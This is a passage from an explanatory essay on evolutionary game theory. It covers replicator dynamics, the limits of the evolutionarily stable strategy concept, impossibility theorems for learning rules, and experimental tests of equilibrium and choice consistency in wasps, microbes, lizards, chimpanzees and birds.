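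Mutants can destroy an equilibrium that is not an ESS. In an example from *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, two B players get 1 each, and players in any other pairing get 0, so everyone playing A is an equilibrium but not an ESS. If a share *x* plays B, B earns *x*, A earns 0 and the average is *x*². The share of B grows at the rate *x*(*x* − *x*²) = *x*²(1 − *x*), which is positive whenever both strategies are present. B mutants therefore take over, but slowly at first because they seldom meet each other. Solving the equation shows that they need about 103 units of time to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half, and fewer than 6 more to reach 99 per cent.

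Counting only strict equilibria would exclude this case, but it would also exclude the even split in the Hawk–Dove game, even though every population containing both hawks and doves moves toward that split.

In 1980 Ethan Akin proved that, under the equation, strictly dominated strategies die out in the long run if every strategy is present at the start. As they become rare, strategies that were worthwhile only against them begin to die out too. Selection therefore eliminates the same strategies that Bernheim's players rule out by reasoning from their knowledge that everyone is rational. But a strategy that never does better than another, and sometimes does worse, can survive if the opposing strategies against which it does worse die out first.

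Akin's result depends on the rule of change, and it fails under some rules that seem more sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm in which rock–paper–scissors has a fourth strategy, Twin, which always earns slightly less than Paper. Under the replicator equation, Twin declines relative to Paper at a steady rate and disappears. Suppose instead that people consider all the strategies, including unused ones, and switch to any that currently earns more than their own. When Rock is common, Paper and Twin both beat it, so people switch to both. From many starting points, the population cycles forever and Twin never dies out, even though Paper is always the better choice.

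### Populations that never settle

In rock–paper–scissors, a population can fail to converge even though the game has only one equilibrium. Let a win be worth *w*, a loss −*l* and a draw 0, and let *r*, *p* and *s* be the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors. The only equilibrium is one third of each, whatever *w* and *l* are. We can see whether the population approaches it by tracking the product *rps*, which is largest when the shares are equal and falls to zero when any strategy disappears.

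The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, which here is the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average payoff. The payoffs add up to *w* − *l*. The average payoff is (*w* − *l*)(*rp* + *ps* + *sr*), because every meeting between different strategies produces one win and one loss. The product therefore grows at the proportional rate

(*w* − *l*)[1 − 3(*rp* + *ps* + *sr*)].

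The expression in square brackets is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise. If the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, for example, it is 0.07. The direction of change therefore depends only on the sizes of the win and the loss:

| Payoffs | Product of the shares | What the population does |
|---|---|---|
| A win gains more than a loss costs | Rises | Spirals in to equal shares |
| They are the same size | Stays constant | Circles forever |
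| A loss costs more than a win gains | Falls | Spirals out |

A population that spirals out is almost all Rock for a time, then almost all Paper, then almost all Scissors, and each phase lasts longer than the one before. The equal mixture is still a Nash equilibrium, but the population moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. The equal mixture is an ESS only if a win raises the payoff by more than a loss lowers it, so in these games the ESS test correctly predicts which populations converge.

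With less symmetrical payoffs the test can fail. Consider this version, in which the numbers are payoffs to the row player:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| **Paper** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Each strategy earns 1/3 when the shares are equal, and under the replicator equation nearby populations spiral in to that state. But the equal mixture is not an ESS. A mutant that plays Rock two-thirds of the time and Scissors one-third does as well as the residents against the equal mixture. It earns 6/9 against another mutant, and a resident earns 5/9 against that mutant. The two results differ because the replicator equation here describes animals that each inherit a single act, while the ESS test allows mutants that inherit a mixture. When every animal plays a single act, a surplus of Rock and Scissors does not last, because Rock increases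 at the expense of Scissors. A mutant that mixes the two keeps them in a fixed ratio, so it can invade a population of animals that all mix equally.

The philosophers Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman have criticised biologists for relying on the ESS, because showing that a strategy is an ESS shows that it would last but not that it is likely to evolve. Suppose hunting hare in the stag hunt had a payoff of 1.8 instead of 1. Hunting stag would still be an ESS, but only populations in which more than 90 per cent already hunted stag would move towards it. In 2010 Huttegger and Zollman studied a game in which a needy animal can send a costly signal for help. Honest, costly signalling is an ESS there. Yet in the cases where biologists would expect it, more starting points led to states without communication than to honest signalling, and a biologist who looked only for ESSs would have missed those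 states because they are not ESSs. Huttegger and Zollman also found stable populations that mixed honesty with deception.

### Limits on learning rules

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no rule in a large class leads to an equilibrium in every game. These rules are "uncoupled", meaning that how a player adjusts her strategy depends on her own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. This is a natural restriction, because it is usually easier to see what people do than why they do it.

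One proof uses a game by James Jordan. Ann, Ben and Cat each choose between two acts. Ann wants to differ from Ben, Ben wants to differ from Cat, and Cat wants to differ from Ann. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each act with probability 0.5. If Cat's payoffs change so that she gains slightly more from differing when Ann chooses the first act than when Ann chooses the second, the equilibrium changes too. Ben and Cat still choose each act with probability 0.5, but Ann has to choose the second act with a probability of, say, 0.51, because otherwise Cat would not be indifferent between her two acts.

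A rule that always leads to equilibrium must leave Ann at 0.51 in the changed game. Her own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule does not use Cat's payoffs to adjust Ann's play. The rule must therefore also leave Ann at 0.51 in the original game when the others mix equally, although it should bring her back to 0.5. The same is true of Ben and Cat, so no player corrects their own deviations, and each responds only to the player they want to differ from. Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small deviations then grow as they pass around the circle, so the equilibrium is unstable.

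Hart and Mas-Colell's proof does not assume that players try to increase their payoffs, so the obstacle to reaching equilibrium is a lack of information, not of rationality. They contrast their result with Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that rational players who know their own payoffs and the others' choices are in equilibrium. Uncoupled players have exactly this information, which is enough to keep them in an equilibrium but does not guarantee that they will reach one.

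The theorem applies to smooth rules without randomness, under which players respond only to the current state. Players who remember and experiment can do better. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), proved that two periods of memory are enough to reach a pure equilibrium, if the game has one. A player repeats her act if no one changed acts between the two periods and her own act was a best response. Otherwise she chooses at random. Once the players happen to play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they repeat it forever. This is closer to a blind search than to learning, and it can take a very long time, because even twenty players with two acts each have more than a million possible combinations.

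*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) reports that other procedures of this kind bring play close to equilibrium even when players cannot see what their opponents do. Toonsi and Shamma study rules that involve no randomness but let each player store extra information, such as a forecast of her payoffs. For almost any game with an equilibrium in which every act has some probability, they can design an uncoupled rule that reaches that equilibrium when play starts nearby. But they also construct pairs of games for which no rule succeeds in both. An earlier paper, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), shows that some rules of this type work only if they are internally unstable, which makes them poor models of how anyone learns.

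### Would it help to know everything?

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem leaves open whether players who know each other's payoffs could follow a rule that always leads to equilibrium. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proved that in some games no such rule exists, if the rule must be continuous and free of randomness, depend only on the current state, and leave players where they are once they are in equilibrium. Convergence here means that one can assign a number to every state so that the number always falls until play reaches an equilibrium, and equilibria that are connected to each other have the same number.

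Their example is a game with three strategies per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every path led downhill to the loop, play would eventually carry all possible states into a thin ring around it. The space of all states has no holes, so the loop can shrink to a point within that space. Play would leave the loop in place and carry every stage of the shrinking into the ring. The loop could then shrink to a point inside the ring, which is impossible because the ring has a hole in the middle.

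Games with a continuous loop of equilibria are rare, and a slight change in the payoffs usually leaves a finite number of separate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that a rule then exists, because one can choose an equilibrium and have the players move straight towards it. They also prove a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria. It is not limited to these rare games, but it assumes that players stay put in every approximate equilibrium. In their 2022 preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, this version holds up to an error of about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

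Two of the same researchers have since pointed out that this result depends heavily on how convergence is defined. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note that moving straight towards a chosen equilibrium works even in the game with the loop, if convergence only requires every path to end at some equilibrium. The theorem excludes only an orderly approach to the loop as a whole. The researchers now think the real obstacle is computation, because players must find an equilibrium before they can head for it.

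Finding a Nash equilibrium can be very hard. If we knew which strategies each player uses in an equilibrium of a two-player game, we could find the probabilities by solving linear equations, but with 30 strategies each there are about 10¹⁸ combinations to check. Computer scientists proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in PPAD has a solution, but no one knows a fast method that works for all of them, and most researchers doubt that there is one. Deciding whether a game has an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) appears to be harder still, because an ESS may not exist and a candidate must withstand every possible mutant. Vincent Conitzer showed that this problem is among the hardest in a class believed to extend beyond NP.

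These results leave open whether a realistic learning rule could always reach equilibrium. Each step of a rule might be easy to compute even if reaching equilibrium took longer than the age of the universe. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with easy steps converges in every game unless all PPAD problems have fast solutions. They proved that if rules from either of two families did converge in every game, similarly unlikely consequences would follow, but the general conjecture is open. They also showed that the usual method of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and uses only its outputs, will probably not work for this conjecture.

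These are all worst-case results. The Hawk–Dove game is trivial to solve, and nobody has shown that the games people and animals actually play are among the hard ones. But the results do undermine the assumption that players will eventually reach an equilibrium whatever the game.

### What learners can achieve

Hart and Mas-Colell list several classes of games in which uncoupled rules do lead to equilibrium. They include two-player zero-sum games and games like Cournot's, in which repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves a single outcome.

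The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a more general reply in 1993. In their model, players meet repeatedly. Each knows her own payoffs, has beliefs about the others' strategies for the whole series of meetings, and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule. She always chooses what is best for her in the long run. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players eventually come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that no one initially ruled out anything that actually happens. This does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because Bayesian learners use the whole history of play.

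However, the condition on initial beliefs is hard to meet. Suppose two people repeatedly play matching pennies, and each believes that the other chooses heads with some fixed probability. Each will estimate that probability and choose whichever side is better against it, so neither behaves as the other thought possible. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, there are games in which perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another. A player who acts on a prediction reveals information, and her opponent may respond by changing his behaviour. Even where Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, an equilibrium of the repeated game need not be an equilibrium of the game played once. For example, Cournot's two owners might keep restricting output because each fears that the other would retaliate.

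Eliminating regret is a weaker result than reaching equilibrium, and it requires much less of learners. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned by sticking to the best single act throughout. Several simple rules bring average regret to zero in the long run, whatever the opponents do. The running-total rule does this if the player takes suitably small steps. Suppose two Hawk–Dove players take turns, one playing Hawk in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Each earns an average of 1 per round. Either would have earned only 0.5 by always playing Hawk or always playing Dove, so neither has any regret. But they are not playing the mixed equilibrium, in which both would sometimes play Hawk in the same round.

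If nobody has regrets, the record of play approaches a "coarse" correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing herself in advance to a single act. Under a stricter test, a player has no regrets only if she would not have done better by replacing one act with another every time she used it. Rules that pass this test lead to a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow private signals that none of them would gain by disobeying. Uncoupled rules can therefore guarantee correlated equilibrium in every game, but they cannot guarantee Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which the players' choices must be coordinated either in the equilibrium itself, as in a correlated equilibrium, or by the learning process, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

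If the players in a zero-sum game have no regret, their average behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, but their behaviour at any moment may not. For example, if two players of matching pennies follow the replicator equation, their probabilities circle the equilibrium forever. Each circuit returns the probabilities to where they started, so neither act can have earned more than the other on average. The opponent must therefore have given both acts equal probability on average. But an observer who recognised the cycle could predict the players' choices and beat them. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* cites cases in which day-to-day behaviour is chaotic while the averages converge.

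In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose replacing equilibrium as the general prediction with the set of states to which play can return, given arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Every learning rule of the kind Milionis and colleagues consider leads to such a set, but the set may be too large to be useful. In rock–paper–scissors with equal wins and losses, it includes every possible state under the replicator equation.

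### Small populations

The replicator equation assumes an infinitely large population, in which chance averages out and an individual's strategy does not affect whom it meets. Neither is true in a small population. An animal cannot meet itself, so each Hawk has one fewer Hawk among its possible opponents than a Dove has. When *N* animals play the Hawk–Dove game, Hawks and Doves do equally well if there are *N*/2 + 1 Hawks, which is 51 per cent of a population of 100 but 60 per cent of a population of 10. In a population of two, a single Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0.

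Selection in a very small population therefore favours whatever outscores the others, even at a cost to its bearer. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if no opponent can earn more than the player who uses it. They give an example in which the insuperable strategy is strictly dominated:

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y |
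|---|---|---|
| **X** | 2 | 5 |
| **Y** | 4 | 8 |

A player who wants a high payoff always does better by choosing Y. But when X meets Y, X gets 5 and Y gets 4. Suppose a population consists of one animal that plays X and one that plays Y. At each step, one animal is chosen to reproduce, with probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces an animal chosen at random. X eventually replaces Y with probability 5/9. Hamilton called behaviour like X spite, because it harms the actor but harms others more.

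In a larger population, selection seldom rewards an animal for harming one rival, but chance can still spread a mutant that could not invade an infinite population. In a population of *N*, a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has a probability of 1/*N* of eventually taking over, so selection favours a mutant if its probability is higher than that. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and the population is large, selection favours a mutant if its strategy would do better than the resident one when used by a third of the population. Suppose that hunting hare in the stag hunt paid 0.5. Hare would still be an ESS, because a rare stag hunter almost always hunts alone. But stag does better once more than a quarter of the population hunts it. Because a quarter is less than a third, selection favours a single stag hunter, although its descendants usually die out.

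Population size can also reverse the direction of selection. Chalub and Souza consider a Hawk–Dove game in which the food adds 3 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, so the equilibrium has 30 per cent Hawks. In their calculations, a single Hawk mutant is more likely than a neutral one to take over a population of up to 13, and less likely to take over a larger one.

Whether selection leads to an equilibrium also depends on whom the players meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under the replicator equation, cooperation dies out. Martin Nowak and Robert May placed the players on a grid, where they met only their neighbours. Defectors still took over when the reward for exploiting a cooperator was large. When the reward was small, cooperators and defectors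 coexisted in a repeating pattern. When it was intermediate, clusters of each kept invading the other without settling down.

Chalub and Souza found little evidence on whether animals in small populations really are more aggressive. Members of small populations are often close relatives, and relatives tend to fight less, which could hide the effect.

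## Do animals and microbes behave as rational players would?

Biologists can test animals in two ways that resemble the tests economists apply to people. They can check whether the frequencies of different behaviours in a population match an equilibrium, and whether an individual's choices fit a stable order of preference. Animals may pass one test and fail the other. For example, a wasp that digs a burrow one day and moves into an old one the next looks inconsistent, but its population may be in equilibrium.

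### Wasps that dig and wasps that move in

Females of the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus* nest in underground burrows, which they stock with food for their larvae. A wasp usually digs and stocks a burrow alone. Occasionally two wasps stock the same burrow and fight whenever they meet, and only one of them lays an egg there. The biologist Jane Brockmann followed marked wasps for four summers in Michigan and one in New Hampshire. In *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp* (1979), Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins tested two game-theoretic models against her records.

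In the biologists' first game, some wasps start a burrow and others join them. Both strategies can last only if they are equally successful on average. The biologists rejected this game because founders did about twice as well as joiners, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, a history that draws on early researchers' memories.

In the second game, wasps know less. Diggers often have to abandon a burrow that has become temporarily unsuitable. A wasp that enters an existing burrow avoids digging, but it cannot tell an abandoned burrow from one whose owner is out. If few wasps enter, they find plenty of empty burrows. As more enter, the empty ones run out and wasps increasingly end up sharing, which is an unfortunate side effect of looking for empty burrows.

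Brockmann and her colleagues measured success as the number of eggs laid for each hour a wasp committed to a burrow. In New Hampshire, digging produced 0.96 eggs per 100 hours and entering produced 0.84, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second game's predictions fitted this population well but failed in Michigan. In *The group delusion* (2010), Dawkins still described the prediction as fulfilled only "with reservations".

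The same wasp might dig one time and enter the next, so individuals seem to play a mixed strategy rather than belonging to two fixed types. However, equal success alone is weak evidence for the game-theoretic explanation. Digging and entering might be equally successful however many wasps did each, and then nothing would keep their frequencies stable. A stronger test would increase the number of enterers and check whether entering became less successful.

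Brockmann and colleagues could only conjecture that wasps from elsewhere had brought in genes that kept the Michigan population from adapting to local conditions. Peter Hammerstein and Susan Riechert gave the same explanation for a similar result in the spider *Agelenopsis aperta*. The spider's contests over territory fitted the predicted equilibrium in a desert grassland but not beside a stream, where conditions are easier. The explanation is better supported for the spiders, because later work showed that the two populations differ genetically and that many genes flow into the streamside one.

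A model may fit behaviour well even if it describes the wrong game. The lengths of male dung flies' contests over females seemed roughly to match the war of attrition, in which equal rivals each give up at a random time. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, further work showed that the rivals are probably not equal, because the male who already holds the female has an advantage. According to the same history, biologists who use these models assume that selection has produced the best available behaviour. A match suggests that they have identified the right selective forces, but it does not test that assumption.

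### Sons for a crowded host

Sex ratios allow more precise tests, because the theory predicts a specific ratio that researchers can check by counting offspring. *The evolutionarily stable strategy, animal contests, parasitoids, pest control and sociality* credits Hamilton's theory with broadly explaining the extreme sex ratios of parasitoid wasps, whose young develop in or on other insects. But crowded *Nasonia* wasps produced a surplus of males on hosts that other wasps had already used, and Hamilton's formula could not account for it.

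In 1980 John Werren showed that a mother who arrives second should follow a different rule. Suppose the first mother has laid 100 eggs, 10 of them sons, and the second adds only 10. If all 10 are sons, there are 90 females and 20 males on the host, so her sons can expect 45 matings. If only five are sons, there are 95 females and 15 males, so her sons can expect about 32 matings. Adding her five daughters gives a total of about 37, so she does best with sons alone. If she adds 100 eggs instead of 10, her sons compete mostly with one another, and she does best with about 22 sons.

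Werren found that second mothers in *Nasonia* adjusted their sex ratios in this way, producing a larger share of sons when they laid relatively few eggs. Crowding can also produce a surplus of males if more daughters than sons die as larvae, so researchers have to account for these deaths before they attribute a sex ratio to the mother.

Fig wasp mothers die inside the fig where they lay their eggs, so researchers can count how many laid eggs in each fig. Edward Allen Herre did this for several Panamanian species in the 1980s and found that the share of sons rose with the number of mothers, as Hamilton's formula predicts. In 1987 he reported that species that regularly encounter varying numbers of mothers adjusted their sex ratios more accurately than species that rarely do. This is expected if selection shaped the adjustment, since selection can only improve responses to situations that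 occur. It is harder to explain if the wasps work out the best ratio each time.

The researchers in these studies counted offspring, but they calculated the payoffs of other sex ratios from assumptions about who mates with whom. If many males mated away from the host, the predicted ratio would change.

### Games in a flask

Experimenters can start a population of microbes with any mixture of strategies, which Brockmann could not do. In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden did this with yeast. Yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks sucrose into simpler sugars outside the cell. A cell keeps only about 1 per cent of the sugar it produces, and the rest diffuses away. The researchers mixed these "cooperators" with a "cheater" strain that lacks the gene for the enzyme and lives on its neighbours' sugar.

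The researchers found that growth rises steeply when sugar is scarce and then levels off, roughly as the amount of sugar raised to the power 0.15. If the sugar available in a population of cooperators is 1, a single cooperator among cheaters has only the 0.01 it keeps. Because 0.01^0.15 is about 0.5, it still gets half the full benefit, while the cheaters get almost nothing. A single cheater among cooperators has 0.99 of the sugar, which gives it 99.8 per cent of the full benefit without the burden of making the enzyme. If growth were proportional to sugar, one strain would always win, because the cooperator's extra 1 per cent would either outweigh the burden of making the enzyme or fail to, whatever the neighbours did.

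Each strain therefore does better when it is rare, as Hawks and Doves do. The researchers grew mixed cultures, moved a sample to fresh medium each day, and tracked the share of each strain. Cultures that started with different shares moved towards the same one. When the researchers made cooperation a greater burden by limiting a nutrient that the cooperators could not make, the outcome shifted in favour of cheaters. This is better evidence than the digger wasps provide, because the researchers changed both the frequencies and the payoffs. But they had built the two strains for the experiment. Ordinary yeast cells adjust their output of the enzyme to the sugar around them, so one strain can cooperate when sugar is scarce and cheat when it is plentiful.

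Some microbes have no stable mixture of strains to settle into. In *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors*, Kerr, Riley and colleagues (2002) used three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*: one that produces a toxin called colicin, one that is sensitive to it, and one that is resistant. The producers kill the sensitive cells. The resistant cells outgrow the producers because they do not carry the toxin genes. The sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones because resistance alters proteins that cells also use to take in nutrients.

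The researchers grew all three strains together in three settings and transferred them regularly to fresh medium. In shaken flasks, the producers soon eliminated the sensitive strain. The resistant cells, no longer held back by sensitive cells, then displaced the producers. On plates where each transfer preserved the spatial pattern of the colonies, all three strains survived, with patches of each strain spreading into those of another. When the researchers scrambled the pattern at each transfer, diversity collapsed as it had in the flasks. Because the bacteria were the same in every setting, the different outcomes came from which cells they encountered.

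In 2004 Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley reported a similar cycle among strains living in the intestines of mice, although The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* noted that other researchers were not yet convinced. One strain can replace another for many reasons, which are much harder to rule out in an intestine than on a plate.

### The lizard cycle

The best-known wild example of rock–paper–scissors involves side-blotched lizards in California. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) describes three forms of male, with orange, blue or yellow throats. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that orange males are aggressive, hold large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males resemble females and sneak matings on the orange males' territories, which are too large to guard well. Blue males guard their mates closely and keep the yellow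 males out.

Sinervo and Lively estimated each form's mating success from their field data and used the estimates in a model that predicted the three forms would rise and fall in turn. Over six years, the most common form did change from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue. Each form could also increase when rare, as the game requires.

Six years covers only about one turn of the cycle, which is too short to tell whether the population cycles indefinitely, spirals towards a steady mixture or is driven by changes in the environment. The researchers also observed the frequencies without altering them, so the case depends on how well the estimated payoffs match the changes that followed.

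Other processes can keep several forms in a population. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, review these processes and complain that researchers often fail to test the alternatives. Different forms may suit different parts of a varied habitat, or animals with two versions of a gene may be fitter than those with two copies of either version. In both cases, a form need not do better because it is rare, so there may be no game between the forms.

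Even where rarity helps, it can help for different reasons. In many damselfly species, some females look like males, which may spare them unwanted matings that can last for hours. One explanation is that males mistake them for other males. If so, their success should depend on how many real males there are for each imitator. Another is that males learn to look for whichever kind of female is common, in which case success should depend on how common each female form is, regardless of the number of males. Falk and colleagues point out that the two hypotheses predict different equilibria, so researchers can tell them apart by measuring the right ratio.

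### Chimpanzees and people in the same game

Chimpanzees learn during their lifetimes, so their choices could match an equilibrium without natural selection having acted on those choices. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, studied three mother-child pairs of chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. The two animals in a pair sat at separate touchscreens, and each pressed a square on the left or the right. The Matcher won food if they chose the same side, and the Mismatcher won food if they chose different sides. After each trial, both saw what the other had chosen, but they received no information beforehand about each other's payoffs.

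The researchers used three versions of the game, changing only the Matcher's payoffs. Oddly, only the Mismatcher's behaviour should change in equilibrium. Suppose a match on the left pays the Matcher three times as much as a match on the right. If the Mismatcher chose each side equally often, the Matcher would always go left, and the Mismatcher would then do better by always going right. The Matcher is indifferent only if the Mismatcher chooses right three times as often as left, or 75 per cent of the time. The Mismatcher's own payoffs are the same on both sides, so the Matcher must still choose each side half the time to keep the Mismatcher indifferent.

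Equilibrium required Mismatchers to choose right 50, 75 and 80 per cent of the time in the three versions. They did so 50, 73 and 79 per cent of the time, while Matchers chose right about half the time. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, a village in Guinea, also played the third version. In that version, the chimpanzees' choice rates differed from equilibrium by 0.02 on average, and the people's by about 0.13.

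Six chimpanzees from three families are a small sample for a conclusion about the species. They also played against relatives, while the people played against unrelated strangers. Martin and colleagues argue that kinship should have made the chimpanzees less competitive and so taken them further from equilibrium, but this assumes that relatives would treat the food as shared. The chimpanzees also played many more trials than the people, although they were still closer to equilibrium when the researchers compared only the first 400 trials of each group. That comparison does not account for the chimpanzees' earlier experience with touchscreens in other experiments, which may also explain why they responded faster (in about 660 milliseconds, compared with 900 for the people).

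Pay seems less likely to explain the difference. The players in Japan had no financial incentive and those in Bossou had a very strong one, yet the two groups played similarly, and their departures from equilibrium were typical of people in other experiments.

Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees keep better track of their opponents than people do. This fits an idea of their co-author, the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa, that human ancestors lost some skills of perception and memory as their brains made room for language. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu, for example, could glance at nine numerals on a screen and touch them in order after they were covered, with more than 80 per cent accuracy. In the statistical analysis, the chimpanzees' choices responded more strongly than the people's to the opponent's recent moves. But the analysis left out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions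 in which an animal pressed one side almost all the time, and the difference in learning rates was only moderately significant (*p* = 0.04).

The learning result also complicates the claim that chimpanzees play the equilibrium. In equilibrium, the opponent's past choices contain no useful information, so a player has no reason to respond to them. Animals that keep adjusting to each other may choose each side at the equilibrium rate over many trials while being predictable from one trial to the next. The sessions with a strong bias to one side also suggest that the averages were closer to equilibrium than play within sessions was.

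An experiment that Daeyeol Lee and colleagues published in 2004 shows how learning can produce such averages. Rhesus monkeys played matching pennies against a computer. When it chose at random, they strongly favoured one side, which did not make them win less often because every strategy does equally well against a random opponent. When the computer began to exploit patterns in their past choices, they moved towards an even split. When it also exploited the way they responded to winning and losing, their choices became nearly random. The monkeys did not need to understand the game, because any predictable habit made them win less often. Pairs of chimpanzees may have trained each other in the same way.

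### Testing an individual's consistency

The monkeys' and chimpanzees' choice rates show how they respond to an opponent, but not whether they have stable preferences. To test this, researchers usually have an animal choose between foods, with no opponent. According to Bateson's *Rational Choice Behavior* (2010), an animal that gives each option a fixed value and picks the best should make transitive choices, and adding an inferior option should not make it choose one of the others more often.

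People fail the second test. Bateson describes an experiment in which shoppers could buy large cans of baked beans from an expensive, high-quality brand or a cheap, low-quality one. When the shop added small cans of the high-quality brand that cost more for their size, sales of that brand's large cans rose. The small cans acted as a decoy by making the large ones look like a bargain.

Bateson, Healy and Hurly tried the same thing with wild rufous hummingbirds in 2003, using artificial flowers:

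| Flower | Nectar | Sugar in the nectar |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 20 µl | 40% |
| Large | 40 µl | 20% |
| Decoy for the concentrated flower | 10 µl | 30% |
| Decoy for the large flower | 30 µl | 10% |

Each decoy is worse than its target in both respects, so a bird that values flowers consistently should ignore it. But adding the decoy for the large flower shifted the birds' preference towards the large flower. Adding the other decoy shifted their preference towards the concentrated flower, which even took a larger share of all visits than it had when there were only two kinds of flower.

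A bird that compares ranks instead of amounts would behave this way. With only two kinds of flower, the concentrated flower ranks first for sugar and second for volume, and the large flower the reverse. Adding the decoy for the concentrated flower moves the large flower from second to last for sugar and leaves the other ranks the same. The concentrated flower therefore looks better, although neither flower has changed.

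Other animals have violated transitivity. Sharoni Shafir gave honeybees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of nectar. Some bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but also D to A. In 2001 Thomas Waite reported a similar result in gray jays. The birds could hop 28 centimetres into a tube for one raisin, 42 for two or 56 for three. They preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but did not prefer one to three. This may be because a bird pays attention to the extra distance when the difference in food is small, and to the food when the difference is large. In 2002 Shafir, Waite and Brian Smith found that decoys also changed the preferences of both honeybees and gray jays.

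Organisms without brains can also choose inconsistently. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell, foods that differed in quality and in how brightly lit they were. Slime moulds avoid light, so a richer food could have a drawback. Their preferences were transitive, unlike those of some honeybees, but adding an inferior third option changed their preference between the other two. Economists regard both transitivity and independence from such added options as basic requirements of rational choice.

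Passing these tests does not show that an animal reasons either. Psychologists have tried to detect reasoning by training animals on pairs from a series in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. Most animals then choose B over D, although they have never seen the two together. An animal could infer this from the order of the series, but it could also choose B without inferring anything if it values B more for having appeared with A, which always earned a reward. D appeared with E, which never did. Bateson concludes that simpler mechanisms could explain most of the apparent evidence of reasoning in animals.

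### When selection favours inconsistent choices

Inconsistent choices may come from useful rules of thumb that sometimes fail. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* gives the economist Ariel Rubinstein's example of a shopper with a long catalogue who looks only at the first and last items and picks the better one. Her choice depends on the order of the pages, so she may choose A when B is available and B when A is available. The rule may still serve her well if reading the whole catalogue would take too long. A hummingbird could likewise save time or brain tissue by using a rule of thumb to rank flowers.

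Another explanation is that intransitive choices can maximise fitness, as they do in a model that Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer published in 2007. As Veit (2024) summarises it in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, an animal trying to survive the winter chooses between places to feed. The food is equally nourishing everywhere, but the places differ in the chance of finding it and in the danger from predators. The best choices are intransitive when the animal's energy reserves are neither very high nor very low.

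A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A bird must find one item of food before nightfall or it will starve. It has time for two trips, and it stays safely at home once it has eaten. Three feeding places have these risks per trip:

| Place | Finds food | Finds nothing | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| **B** | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| **C** | 70% | 10% | 20% |

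On its last trip, a hungry bird should go wherever it is most likely to find food and survive, so it should prefer C to B and B to A. On the first trip it must also consider what it can do if it finds nothing. Suppose that the same two places will be available both times:

- Between A and B, the second trip would be to B. Starting at A gives a survival chance of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65, and starting at B gives 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.675. The bird should start at B.
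- Between B and C, the second trip would be to C. Starting at B gives 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.745, and starting at C gives 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.77. The bird should start at C.
- Between A and C, the second trip would again be to C. Starting at A gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79, and starting at C gives 0.77. The bird should start at A.

The best first choices therefore form a cycle, with B over A, C over B and A over C. Going to A first is a good idea only if the bird has a strong second chance, which C provides but B does not.

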